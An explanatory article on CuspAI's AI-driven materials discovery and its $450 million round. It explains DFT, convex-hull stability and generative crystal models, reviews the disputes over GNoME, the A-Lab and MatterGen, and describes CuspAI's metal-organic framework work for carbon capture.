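# CuspAI's AI Materials Foundry and its $450 million funding round

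## How a new material is found, and why it takes years

CuspAI, a company in Cambridge, England, uses artificial intelligence to design new materials. On 20 July 2026 it launched the AI Materials Foundry, a network of more than 45 companies, laboratories and data owners, and confirmed a $450 million funding round, according to TNW's *A British AI lab signed up Nvidia, Meta and Samsung*. Chad Edwards and Max Welling founded the company in 2024. In GBx's *CuspAI’s Dr Chad Edwards on Building Two Unicorns Before Turning 35*, Edwards, a chemist and the chief executive, describes spending a doctorate trying to make materials in a laboratory and then helping a quantum-computing firm grow from 14 employees to 550. Welling, the chief technology officer, took a doctorate in theoretical physics, switched to machine learning, and later held senior posts at Qualcomm and Microsoft, according to a biography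 from the conference organiser Deep Learning Indaba. In 2013 Welling and Diederik Kingma introduced the variational autoencoder, an early generative AI model, one that produces new examples instead of scoring existing ones.

### From a wanted property to a factory

The search for a material usually begins with a need. A water company wants a solid that traps one pollutant and lets everything else through, or a chipmaker wants a metal that still conducts well in very thin wires. *Quantitative Benchmark for Time to Market (QBTM) for New Materials Innovation* (2016), from the US standards agency NIST, divides the work into four stages. Design begins when somebody states the intent to find a material for a given use and ends with a candidate composition. Development begins with making the material in a laboratory and ends when the developers have a composition and a production method that they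 think will work at commercial scale. Manufacturing covers trials on production equipment and ends with a fixed process and a specification. Deployment ends when the finished product is first used commercially.

The design stage must consider both a material's composition (which elements, in what proportions) and its structure, the arrangement of its atoms. Diamond and graphite are both pure carbon, but their different structures give them very different properties. Chemists can choose a composition but cannot simply choose a structure, because atoms settle into low-energy arrangements. Researchers therefore have to predict which arrangements those are and whether they will last. After synthesis, they measure the sample, first to check that it has the predicted structure and then to see whether it has the desired property.

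The National Academies' *Materials Development and Commercialization Process*, a chapter from a late-1990s American study, gives durations for its stages, which NIST did not. It allows 3 to 10 years to develop a concept into a laboratory-scale proof that the material works, and from zero to more than 20 years to get from the laboratory to prototype production. Even when a new material succeeded, a complete switch from the old one typically took 10 to 25 years. These figures are old, but the National Academies' *Frontiers of Materials Research* (2019) still gave 20 years as the typical time from discovery to deployment in many industries. Coyne (2026), in *CuspAI*, an article for Kleiner Perkins, the venture firm that co-led the funding round, puts discovery at "10+ years of trial and error", an investor's round number that covers only the first part of the process.

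The CuspAI web page *Join the materials discovery revolution* lists five steps: define, generate, simulate, synthesise and scale. The first three fall within NIST's design stage. A program that cut design from years to an afternoon would not shorten development, manufacturing or deployment unless it also picked materials that were easier to make.

### Computing a material before making it

A material's properties follow from how its electrons arrange themselves around its atomic nuclei. An equation from quantum mechanics describes this arrangement, but solving it directly is infeasible for more than a few electrons. Every electron repels every other, so an exact description has to track all of their positions at once.

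Density functional theory (DFT) is the standard way round the difficulty. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn showed in 1964 that the electron density, a single number at each point in space, is enough to determine the lowest energy of the whole system. Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham then made the idea practical by replacing the real electrons with fictitious ones that do not interact but have the same total density. A DFT program starts with a guess at the density, works out the electric environment it would create, solves for the fictitious electrons' orbitals in that environment, and calculates a new density from them. It repeats these steps until the density stops changing. The result is the energy of one arrangement of atoms. To find the arrangement the atoms would settle into, the program repeatedly moves them slightly towards lower energy and redoes the whole calculation.

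Solving for the orbitals takes the most computation. In the standard procedure, computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons (*Learning the Kohn-Sham map with neural operators*, 2026). Roughly, this is because the program must keep every orbital independent of every other. With N orbitals there are about N² pairs to compare, and the description of each orbital also lengthens in proportion to N, so a system twice as large takes eight times as much computation. A simple crystal might have a repeating unit of 10 atoms, while that of a metal-organic framework (MOF), a porous crystal of metal atoms joined by carbon-based links, might have 200. If the elements are similar, each pass through the loop takes about 8,000 times as much computation for the MOF.

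The cubic law comes from the usual algorithm, not from physics. *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (2026) describes a version whose computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the system. For finding new materials, though, the computing time of an ordinary calculation matters more than the size of the largest possible one, because a search may need millions of calculations.

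To build a machine-learned potential, researchers run DFT on many arrangements of atoms, record the energy and forces for each, and train a neural network to predict those numbers from the atoms' positions alone, without modelling the electrons. Because the network works mostly from each atom's near neighbours, the computation it needs can grow in proportion to the number of atoms. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) demonstrates this for carefully written software (careless versions need far more computation). Berkeley Lab, the US national laboratory, says these potentials are 10,000 times faster than DFT for predictions of similar quality.

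A potential that learns from DFT reproduces DFT's errors, and it can fail on arrangements of atoms unlike those in its training data. *Energy & Force Regression on DFT Trajectories is Not Enough* (Miret, Lee and colleagues, 2025) criticised this dependence on DFT and argued that the potentials of the time could not reliably simulate large systems in motion across diverse materials. A potential for energies and forces also cannot predict some properties, such as whether a solid conducts electricity, which depends on orbitals that the network does not calculate. Other networks predict the electron density directly, but *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* finds that none can yet replace DFT for analysing the electrons in large, chemically complex systems. A search for a new semiconductor therefore still needs DFT for the candidates that pass the faster tests.

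### Energy above the hull

An energy means little by itself. What a chemist wants to know is whether the atoms could lower their energy by rearranging into something else. The first comparison is with the pure elements. For a compound with n atoms of element A and m atoms of element B, the formation energy per atom is

[E(compound) − n·E(A) − m·E(B)] / (n + m)

where E(A) and E(B) are the energies per atom of the pure solids. A negative result means that the compound will not fall apart into its elements. It may still fall apart into other compounds, which is why *The role of decomposition reactions in assessing first-principles predictions of solid stability* (2018) treats the comparison with competing compounds as the more relevant test.

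The convex hull makes that comparison against all the competitors at once. On a chart of every known compound of A and B, with composition along the bottom and formation energy per atom up the side, the hull is the line a string would form if stretched tight beneath the points. Compounds on the hull are stable. For any other compound, the vertical distance down to the hull is its energy above the hull, which is the energy per atom it would release by separating into the stable compounds on either side.

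In an invented example, elements A and B form one known compound, AB, with a formation energy of −1.0 electronvolts (eV) per atom. The electronvolt is the usual unit of energy at the scale of single atoms, and the pure elements are at zero by definition. A computer now proposes A₃B, at −0.4 eV per atom. A₃B is a quarter B, halfway between pure A and AB, so the hull at that composition is at −0.5 eV per atom. A₃B is therefore 0.1 eV per atom above the hull, even though its formation energy is negative. Counting atoms gives the same answer. Four atoms as A₃B have a total of −1.6 eV, while the same four atoms as one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A have −2.0 eV. The difference is 0.4 eV, or 0.1 eV per atom.

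If the program had instead found an arrangement of A₃B at −0.6, that point would lie below the string. The new compound would be stable, and the string would have to pass through it. *WyckoffDiff* (2025) describes this redrawing of the hull whenever a lower-energy compound is found. "Stable" therefore means stable against the competitors included so far, and a compound on the hull today can be above it after the next discovery.

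Even a small error in a formation energy, a little over 0.1 eV per atom in the example, would make the unstable candidate look stable. *A critical examination of compound stability predictions from machine-learned formation energies* (2020) points out that machine-learning models usually predict the formation energy, while stability depends on the much smaller energy difference between a compound and the hull. According to an answer in the forum thread *Energy above hull*, the energies in the Materials Project, a large public database of computed materials, are for absolute zero, so they don't account for how the ranking changes when a furnace or an engine heats the material.

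Researchers therefore use the hull as a filter but allow some materials that lie slightly above it. *Conditional Generative Models Enable Targeted Exploration of MAX Phase Design Space* (2026) classes anything less than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull as metastable, meaning that it could in principle decompose but may persist. Diamond is metastable at room conditions, yet it lasts. A strict filter would exclude some real materials. The oxide NdNiO₂ lies 0.176 eV per atom above the hull in the calculations of *Bulk NdNiO2 is thermodynamically unstable with respect to decomposition* (2021). More than 92% of the oxides that experimenters have observed lie lower, but a few per cent lie at that height or above.

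### Starting from the property

The older way to use these tools is to screen candidates. Researchers list known compounds and variations on them, compute the wanted property for each, and keep the best. Screening can be very fast, but it finds only compounds already on the list.

With a generative model, researchers can start from the property they want and generate structures that might have it. In a variational autoencoder, one network compresses each known structure into a short list of numbers and a second network rebuilds the structure from them. Given a list that corresponds to no known structure, the second network produces a new one. Many recent models for crystals, *WyckoffDiff* among them, use diffusion instead. During training, researchers scramble real crystals step by step and teach a network to undo the scrambling. The network can then turn random noise into a crystal that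 no database contains. To steer either kind of model, researchers label every training example with a property, such as hardness or the ability to absorb a gas, and then specify the value they want when they generate new structures.

The output may not have the property, or even be stable. Each structure is a candidate, a material that no laboratory has yet shown to work, and it goes back through the potential, the hull and finally DFT. The project on MAX phases, a family of layered compounds, did the first part of this, using a machine-learned potential to calculate the energies for the hull. CuspAI's software agent, MIRA, applies the same approach commercially. According to the company's announcement, published in North American Clean Energy as *CuspAI Launches ‘AI Materials Foundry’ a Global Network to Accelerate Breakthrough Discoveries*, a customer might ask for "a semiconductor with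 a target bandgap" or a polymer under a set cost. Kahn reported in *Startup aiming to build AI models for chemistry adds two AI ‘godfathers’* (2025) that Welling's longer-term aim was a single model that takes a request in plain English and returns a chemical recipe.

### Stable, makeable, useful

To make a new material, a chemist needs a recipe as well as a structure. Energy above the hull only compares a finished crystal with its finished competitors, so it can't be used to work out how to make the crystal. When a chemist heats the ingredients together, a competing compound may form faster and use them up, so the target never appears even though its energy is lower. Or the reaction may need a temperature at which one ingredient boils away. Some predicted crystals probably have a workable route that nobody has found, and others may have none.

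Before CuspAI existed in its present form, chemists had complained that many of the candidates from earlier AI searches would be too difficult or expensive to mass-produce, Kahn noted. In March 2025 CuspAI was still trying to develop a model to judge how easily a chemical company could manufacture a given material. By July 2026 Coyne was saying that this ability set the company apart. Coyne's firm has a financial stake in the company, and the article gives no measured success rate for synthesis.

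Much can still go wrong after a material has been synthesised, and the National Academies chapter is largely a list of such problems. One example is copper, which has about 40% less electrical resistance than aluminium. Chip designers knew for some 30 years that copper wiring would make chips faster, but copper atoms diffuse into silicon and stop transistors from working. IBM's researchers found a reliable barrier in 1986, and the company announced chips with copper wiring in 1997. Searching for a better conductor would not have helped, because designers already knew they wanted copper.

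Jet-engine blades grown as a single crystal of metal resist heat better than ordinary ones. Pratt and Whitney had them by the end of the 1960s, but they didn't reach the market until 1982. Some blades of a related design had failed in a military test, and the new ones were expensive because much of each production run was wasted. Early samples of titanium aluminides, alloys about half the weight of the usual engine metals, shattered under the forging hammer. Air Force researchers later made a more workable version, then learned by chance at a conference that the titanium industry had no use for the powder-based process they were developing. When the alloys were ready, after more than 40 years of work, engine designers still preferred metals with a track record.

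Impurities can also improve a material. In 1909 William Coolidge of General Electric made tungsten wire that would bend without breaking, and its long life in light bulbs owed much to potassium that had leached in from the clay crucibles. Coolidge did not know the potassium was there, and a calculation on a perfect crystal of pure tungsten would not have shown its effect.

How long this takes depends heavily on the consequences of failure. Chipmakers can sometimes adopt a promising material within months because a computer crash is rarely fatal, while aircraft makers may need decades. In industries where failure is dangerous, certification can take nearly as long as a patent lasts, according to the chapter. That is a particular problem for a business like CuspAI's, which in 2025 planned to keep part of the rights in each material and collect royalties on its sales. Each year of testing leaves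 one less year to earn royalties before the patent expires.

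## 2023 to 2025: AI predicts materials by the million, and chemists dispute the results

On 29 November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its software had discovered 2.2 million new crystals. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, by its researchers Merchant and Cubuk (2023), put this at "nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". The same day, *Nature* published the DeepMind group's paper alongside one from Berkeley reporting that a robotic laboratory had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Edwards and Welling founded CuspAI the following year. By April 2024 two groups of chemists had closely examined individual compounds and published detailed objections to both papers, which had made it reasonable to believe that computers would supply stable materials in bulk and that robots would make them.

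### GNoME

DeepMind's GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) screens candidate materials. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) started with about 69,000 materials from the Materials Project and trained neural networks to predict a crystal's energy from its atoms and the links between near neighbours. They generated candidates by swapping elements in known crystals. Besides the usual swaps, which replace every atom of an element, they allowed partial swaps, which replace only some of a metal's atoms with another metal. This gave them more than a billion candidates. They scored these with a group of ten networks and used DFT to recalculate the energies of the promising ones. They then added the DFT results to the training data and repeated the process, completing six rounds in all.

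In the first round, DFT confirmed fewer than 6% of the crystals the networks had predicted would be stable. By the end it confirmed more than 80%, and the networks' average error had fallen from 0.021 to 0.011 eV per atom. A second method started from only a chemical formula and tried 100 random arrangements of the atoms. Its success rate rose from under 3% to 33%.

The 2.2 million crystals all lay below the convex hull of previously known compounds. But they also compete with each other, and when the team redrew the hull to include them, only 381,000 (about 17%) were on it. These raised the number of known crystals calculated to be stable from 48,000 to 421,000. People often miss this distinction when they repeat the result. *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (2025), for example, describes all 2.2 million as stable.

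While DeepMind worked from database snapshots taken in 2021, chemists elsewhere kept making new crystals, and 736 structures in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main record of measured inorganic crystals, matched GNoME's predictions. This is good evidence that the method can predict real crystals, but it doesn't give a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the other predicted crystals and chemists had chosen those 736 for their own reasons. The team also recalculated some of its results with a more accurate form of DFT, and 84% of the stable crystals with two or three elements still came out as stable.

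One of the open problems Merchant and colleagues listed was whether anyone could make the crystals. Merchant and Cubuk were less careful in DeepMind's announcement, where they wrote that GNoME had multiplied the number of "technologically viable materials known to humanity".

### Two chemists read the list

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, thought a prediction should be credible, novel and useful. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), they looked through the first 250 entries of a small public archive of GNoME crystals and then turned to the main list of 384,870. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three criteria.

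Some of the problems were easy to spot. About 11% of the main list contained highly radioactive elements such as actinium, promethium and plutonium. The list had roughly 6,750 actinium compounds, although a ton of uranium ore yields less than a milligram of actinium. One entry, TbSmF₃₀, had far more fluorine than its two metal atoms could bind, and much of the fluorine sat in the crystal as separate F₂ molecules. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, told 404 Media (2024) that most high-school students could see something wrong with another prediction, H₂O₁₁.

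A subtler problem affected many more entries. Terbium and samarium are lanthanides, a family of metals with very similar chemistry, and their ions have the same charge and nearly the same size, so in a real crystal they would almost certainly mix at random over the same positions. But a DFT calculation on a small repeating unit must assign one element to each position, and because it models the crystal at absolute zero, it leaves out the entropy that favours mixing at furnace temperatures. GNoME's TbSmSeO₂ therefore has terbium in one set of positions and samarium in another, which makes it look like a new compound. If the metals are mixed, it has the same structure as La₂SeO₂, which chemists already knew.

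GNoME's partial swaps probably made this worse, because each assigns two elements to separate positions. Merchant and colleagues traced 232,477 of their 381,000 stable crystals to such a swap.

False ordering lowers a crystal's symmetry, so Cheetham and Seshadri checked symmetry across the whole list. The four most common symmetry types, covering about a third of the entries, all lacked a centre of symmetry (a point through which every atom has a matching atom on the opposite side). Only one of the 24 most common types in the ICSD lacks a centre, and it accounts for about 1% of structures there.

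They also drew ten entries at random and found a matching known structure in the ICSD for each one. Ten is a small sample, and even if a quarter of the list were novel, a random ten would include no novel entries about once in 18 draws. The symmetry figures are stronger evidence because they cover every entry, although they don't show which crystals are wrong.

DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all the paper's claims and that other scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted crystals. It also said that putting different elements into known structures was deliberate. Cheetham and Seshadri themselves accepted that the predicted compositions were generally credible, and they had argued in earlier work that most breakthroughs come from exploring compounds already on record. A list ten times longer ought to help with that, though someone still has to find the useful entries.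 Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton, pointed out that researchers know the properties of only a fraction of the roughly 50,000 inorganic crystals on record, and doubted that they needed millions more.

### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

The Berkeley paper seemed to answer the complaint that nobody had made the predicted crystals. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described the A-Lab, where robotic arms mix powders, heat them in furnaces and carry the products to an X-ray machine. The targets came from the Materials Project, and the team checked their stability against DeepMind's data. Software trained on published recipes chose the ingredients and the temperature. If less than half the product was the target, a second program identified the unwanted reactions and proposed ingredients that might avoid them.

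The team reported making 41 of 58 targets, though only 37% of the 355 recipes worked. All the targets were on or very near the hull, and within that group, calculated stability did not clearly predict which ones the robots would make. Slow reactions accounted for 11 of the 17 failures. In three others, the team suspected errors in the DFT calculations. Every attempt to make one of these three, La₅Mn₅O₁₆, instead produced LaMnO₃, a well-known compound that the calculations wrongly classed as very unstable.

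The dispute was about the A-Lab's reported successes. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on its structure. The A-Lab's software identified each product by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model structure until its calculated pattern fits the measured one. Palgrave questioned the results on social media within weeks. He and Schoop then led a full reanalysis, published as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

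The reanalysis covered 43 products, because the Berkeley team had made two more by regrinding and reheating samples by hand. Leeman and colleagues counted 36 as claimed full successes and found at least one serious error in the analysis of 35. In 18 cases, the model fitted the X-ray data very badly, sometimes missing strong peaks. In eight, the team had fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted. Three of the compounds were already in the ICSD. The most common error, in 24 cases, was the false ordering that Cheetham and Seshadri also found in GNoME. The predicted structure had different metals in separate positions, but a disordered version was already known, and the data gave no evidence that the robots had made anything else.

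Five of the products were oxides of lead and antimony with some of the antimony replaced by another metal. They are related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used, and chemists had reported disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. In the compound containing tin, X-rays could hardly have shown whether the tin and antimony were ordered, because the two elements have almost the same number of electrons and scatter X-rays almost equally.

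Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley group, replied to Palgrave in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He conceded that "a human can perform a higher-quality" refinement, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

*Nature* did not publish an *Author Correction* until 2026. In it, Szymanski and colleagues wrote that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They had refitted the X-ray data by hand, and reviewers had checked the work. The correction also removed "novel" from the paper's title, which became *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

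| | As published, 2023 | As corrected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made | 41 | 36 |
| Inconclusive | none | 4 |
| Not made | 17 | 17 |
| Recipes that worked | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |

The missing target is a compound that the team had mistakenly included in the software's training data. The original paper also said that, as far as the team knew, nobody had reported making 52 of the 58 targets. The corrected version acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of them.

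The correction settles only part of the dispute in Palgrave and Schoop's favour. Szymanski and colleagues maintain that in all 36 remaining cases the X-ray data fit properly only if the target is present, but they count a partly disordered version of the target as a success. For many of the samples, then, the two sides may agree about what the lab made and disagree about whether it was the predicted compound. The A-Lab's record is still evidence that robots can make a prescribed compound with little help, but no longer evidence that they discovered any.

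### MatterGen

Microsoft's MatterGen is a diffusion model for crystals. It generates a crystal by removing noise, adjusting the atoms' positions and the shape of the repeating unit as it does so. Zeni, Pinsler and Zügner (*MatterGen*, 2023) first trained it to produce stable crystals of all kinds. To steer it towards a chosen property, they added small components to the network and trained them on labelled crystals, instead of retraining the model from scratch.

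*AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026) describes using MatterGen to look for materials for memory chips. The search targeted slightly unstable crystals of hafnium, zirconium and oxygen, about 0.1 eV per atom above the hull, because a search for the lowest energy would have missed the electrically useful form of hafnium oxide. That form typically lies about 0.05 eV per atom above the most stable one.

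In calculations, MatterGen's structures were more than twice as likely to be both new and stable as those of earlier generative models. The version of the paper that *Nature* published in January 2025 included one laboratory test. The researchers had asked the model for materials with a bulk modulus, or resistance to being squeezed, of 200 gigapascals. Collaborators in Shenzhen made one of the candidates, TaCr₂O₆, and measured 169 gigapascals, about 15% below the target. That is a respectable result for a single attempt, but many dense oxides have values between 150 and 250, so it is weak evidence of how well the model can target a chosen property.

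The sample also had a familiar flaw, with tantalum and chromium mixed in the crystal where MatterGen had put them in separate positions. Later in 2025, the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that the product was essentially a disordered compound first reported in 1972, and that this compound was in MatterGen's training data.

### The MIT paper

Aidan Toner-Rodgers, who was working towards an economics doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper in November 2024 that appeared to measure whether AI helped a company's researchers find more materials, which none of the earlier work had done. It described an American company with more than 1,000 researchers that had introduced an AI tool. According to The Decoder, the paper reported that teams using the tool found 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations. The *Wall Street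 Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* all covered the findings, and Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who had just won a Nobel prize, called the paper "fantastic", Futurism reported.

Acemoglu and a colleague, David Autor, later took concerns about the paper to MIT. In *Assuring an accurate research record*, dated 16 May 2025, the university said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Citing student privacy law, it did not disclose its review's findings, and added only that the author was no longer at MIT. Acemoglu and Autor said that nobody should rely on the paper's findings in academic or public discussion. AI may well speed up industrial materials research, but the 44% figure is not evidence that it does, and the size of any effect remains unknown.

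### What a discovery has to show

Leeman and colleagues explain how to prove that a compound is new, mostly by trying to rule out other explanations for the evidence. Suppose a chemist heats elements X, Y and Z to make XYZ. The X-ray pattern might come from a mixture of XY, XZ and YZ, or from unreacted ingredients. If known compounds explain the pattern, there is no need to propose a new one. Even an excellent fit to XYZ isn't conclusive, because different structures can give identical patterns. If the compound is new only because two metals occupy separate positions, the chemist has to show that they do, using another technique if X-rays can't distinguish the metals.

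The chemist also needs to measure the sample's composition separately. This measurement usually averages over everything in the crucible, so the sample should be as pure as possible. The A-Lab counted a product as a success if more than half of it was the target, a threshold that Leeman and colleagues called anomalous in their field.

Cheetham and Seshadri also asked for a demonstrated use, since chemists normally call a compound a material only once it does something. GNoME's lithium conductors show why a new, stable crystal with a promising calculated property may still be useless in a product. The team had picked out 528 crystals that lithium ions might move through easily, as they must in a solid battery. Cheetham and Seshadri objected that the examples in the GNoME paper contained elements such as tellurium and iodine, whose compounds let lithium through but usually break down at the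 voltages a battery needs.

The number of candidates has continued to grow. *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database* (2026) presents 14.6 million structures with 140 properties each. According to the review *From prediction to realization*, AI has predicted millions of stable structures, but experimenters had made only several hundred of them when the predictions were published.

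## June 2024 to May 2026: CuspAI's searches for materials that capture carbon dioxide and remove PFAS

CuspAI came into public view in June 2024. Its first aims were carbon capture and water purification, according to The Star's *British AI startup targets new materials*, a Bloomberg report from the day after the Foundry's launch. For both, it searched among metal-organic frameworks (MOFs), materials that are useful for their empty pores. GNoME and MatterGen mostly proposed dense crystals, and the dispute was over whether the atoms would stay in their predicted positions. A MOF also has to hold together, but its pores must then capture one kind of molecule and let through others that are far more common.

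### How a MOF traps a molecule

ALCF, the supercomputing centre at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, divides a MOF's building blocks into metal-containing inorganic nodes, organic nodes and organic linkers. The linkers join the nodes into a repeating scaffold. The gaps in the scaffold, called pores, are often only a few times wider than the molecules that enter them. A carbon dioxide molecule in a narrow pore has walls on several sides, each of which attracts it weakly. Chemists can strengthen the attraction by leaving some metal atoms exposed or by attaching amines, nitrogen-containing groups that react with carbon dioxide.

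For a gas so dilute that its molecules rarely meet inside the pores, a short formula gives the effect:

concentration in the MOF ÷ concentration outside = average of exp(−E/kT)

Here E is the energy of a gas molecule at one position in the MOF (negative where the MOF attracts it), T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The average runs over all positions and orientations. At 25 °C, kT is about 0.026 eV, so a spot with an energy of −0.3 eV holds about 120,000 times as many molecules as the same volume of gas outside, and a spot at −0.5 eV holds about 280 million times as many. Chemists usually express the same average as a Henry coefficient, and the ratio of two gases' coefficients shows how much more strongly a MOF adsorbs one than the other.

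Very strong binding is a drawback because the operator has to remove the carbon dioxide, usually by heating the MOF, before using it again. Even at 100 °C, the −0.5 eV spot is more than five million times as crowded as the gas outside, a far higher ratio than for the −0.3 eV spot at room temperature. Scientific American reported that the energy for this heating is often the biggest cost after equipment in direct air capture, which takes carbon dioxide out of the open air.

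### Open air and drinking water

Carbon dioxide makes up about 0.04% of air. Even a machine that captured all of it would have to process about 1.4 million cubic metres of air to collect a tonne. At 25 °C and 50% humidity, air also contains about 40 water molecules for every molecule of carbon dioxide, and water readily sticks to the same exposed metal atoms. This is one reason a MOF for a humid coast would need a different structure from one for a dry mountain site, an example from Al Majalla's *AI models are dreaming up the materials of the future*, a reprint of an *Economist* article from March 2025.

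Power-station exhaust contains much more carbon dioxide but is also wet, and drying it first would be too expensive. Well before CuspAI existed, *Data-driven design of metal–organic frameworks for wet flue gas CO2 capture* searched a computer library of more than 300,000 MOFs for sites that would still bind carbon dioxide in preference to nitrogen in wet gas, then tested two MOFs made with the most water-repellent of these sites. Water did not affect how well the two captured carbon dioxide, and they outperformed some commercial materials.

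Laboratory results from concentrated carbon dioxide don't transfer easily to air. *When High Capacity Becomes Undeployable* (2026) collects 618 published measurements on solids loaded with amines, the most thoroughly reviewed class of material for air capture. About 60% of the entries in its core library come from tests in pure carbon dioxide, and only 146 come from tests at 20 to 35 °C in at most 0.06% carbon dioxide. The paper's calculations of the best material for air capture assume dry air.

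Removing PFAS, the long-lasting fluorinated "forever chemicals", from drinking water is harder still in one respect, because they are a problem at concentrations below one part per billion. At one part per billion, a million litres of water contain one gram of PFAS. For PFOS, a PFAS once common in firefighting foam, that is one molecule for about every 28 billion water molecules. Natural organic matter from decaying plants, typically present at a few milligrams per litre, outweighs the PFAS by a factor of thousands and competes for the same pores. Water also breaks down many MOFs by taking the linker's place on the metal, so a MOF that traps PFAS very well in a simulation may dissolve in the treatment tank.

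### A dataset with Meta

Meta's AI researchers had started on carbon capture without CuspAI, working with the Georgia Institute of Technology. *The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery* (Sriram, Choi and colleagues, 2023) presents more than 38 million DFT calculations on over 8,400 MOFs holding carbon dioxide, water or both. The dataset was meant for training machine-learned potentials, because most earlier searches had relied on classical force fields, simple formulas for the forces between atoms that often misjudge strong binding.

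CuspAI joined the work on the successor, Open DAC 2025. *An open dataset of gas adsorption in deformable metal-organic frameworks* (Sriram, Brabson et al., 2025) raised the total to nearly 60 million calculations on about 15,000 MOFs. It added nitrogen and oxygen, which make up most of the air. The data and the trained potentials were released openly. Five of the paper's authors, including Welling, worked at CuspAI.

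CuspAI's main contribution was a set of MOFs that nobody had made. Its generative model is a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, and it writes each MOF as a sequence: a topology (the pattern in which the blocks connect), then the metal clusters, then the linkers. A program called Pormake turns the sequence into a three-dimensional arrangement of atoms. The team generated 53,000 structures this way and screened them with tests that needed little computation. They let each structure settle under a classical force field, simulated its motion at room temperature, and rejected it if it flew apart or collapsed. They also removed structures with overlapping atoms, implausible bonds to the metal, more than 250 atoms in the repeating unit, or pores that were too narrow or too wide. About 4,000 structures (7.5%) passed.

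The team took 460 of those, about 3% of the MOFs in the finished dataset. They picked the structures that added the most variety, because a potential learns more from unfamiliar examples. The 460 are therefore not CuspAI's best guesses at a material for carbon capture. The work was entirely computational.

The most useful finding for anyone searching for MOFs is that the 2023 calculations often overstated how strongly the frameworks bind gas. When a gas molecule enters a framework, the surrounding atoms shift slightly. In the new calculations, the team removed the gas and let the empty framework settle, and it often ended up at a lower energy than it had started with. The 2023 calculations had not used the lowest-energy empty state, so they counted some of the energy from the framework relaxing as part of the adsorption energy. Correcting this weakened the median adsorption energy by more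 than 0.1 eV in every part of the dataset. By the formula above, a 0.1 eV difference at room temperature changes how crowded a binding site becomes by a factor of about 50.

Most earlier searches had treated the framework as rigid. Sriram and colleagues compared rigid and flexible calculations for 976 combinations of MOF and gas. The calculated energies differed by more than 0.05 eV in 15.8% of cases and by more than 0.1 eV in 5.9%. In one MOF, a water molecule made a linker rotate, and the two calculations differed by 0.34 eV. The team says it is an open question whether MOFs that looked promising in rigid searches would still look promising if the framework could flex.

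Sriram and colleagues also attached amines to known MOFs, producing 7,163 modified structures. The amines strengthened the binding of carbon dioxide and water about equally, so they would be little help in humid air. This result is weak evidence because the method did not ensure that the gas molecules started near the amines. They left detailed conclusions for later work.

The best potential trained on this data had an average error of 0.077 eV in the adsorption energy, half that of the best 2023 model. At room temperature, an error of that size still changes the predicted density of gas molecules at a single binding site by a factor of 20. A test against laboratory data went better. For three well-known MOFs, the larger version of UMA, Meta's general-purpose potential, predicted the Henry coefficients for carbon dioxide with an average error of 0.0145 eV, about as large as the disagreement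 between laboratories measuring the same material. UMA did worse than a decades-old classical force field on nitrogen, which was not in the MOF training data.

All three MOFs bind gas weakly and barely change shape, so they were easy cases. In a separate test on 59 MOFs that could deform, the potential trained on the full dataset predicted adsorption energies less accurately than guessing the average. A version trained only on structures that passed chemical checks did much better, but both were poor at identifying which MOFs would deform significantly. Open DAC 2025 gave CuspAI and others better tools for the search, but it left the hardest part of the air-capture problem unsolved. The team did not predict how much carbon dioxide a MOF would hold in humid air, because water molecules cluster in the pores and ordinary simulations get stuck.

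### SkyVault, and fewer than ten materials

In December 2025, Edwards and Welling wrote in CuspAI's *A Year at the Cusp* that materials in a carbon-capture project named SkyVault had gone "from generative design through synthesis and experimental validation in six months". They wrote that the speed mattered less than what the project showed about the system's ability to keep running and improve with experience. They did not give the number of materials, the amount of carbon dioxide any of them held, or a comparison with an existing product.

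Edwards told Bloomberg in July 2026 that, in an early project with Meta's researchers, CuspAI had built a library of 300 trillion possible MOFs and narrowed it to 10. The company managed to make fewer than 10 of them, and none outperformed what was already on the market, Edwards said.

Bloomberg's report does not use the name SkyVault, but both accounts describe a carbon-capture search that reached the laboratory, so they probably refer to the same work. The accounts are compatible because confirming in a laboratory that a material exists and absorbs carbon dioxide counts as "experimental validation", even if the material is worse than something customers can already buy. The December post gave no indication that this might be the case.

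Edwards's figures reveal little about whether CuspAI's models can pick structures that chemists can make, because "fewer than 10" could mean nine or one. Nine would be an excellent result for a first attempt, since earlier AI searches had a reputation for proposing materials that chemists couldn't make, while one would suggest that CuspAI had the same problem. The figures do show that this search did not find a better sorbent (a material that soaks up a gas or a pollutant).

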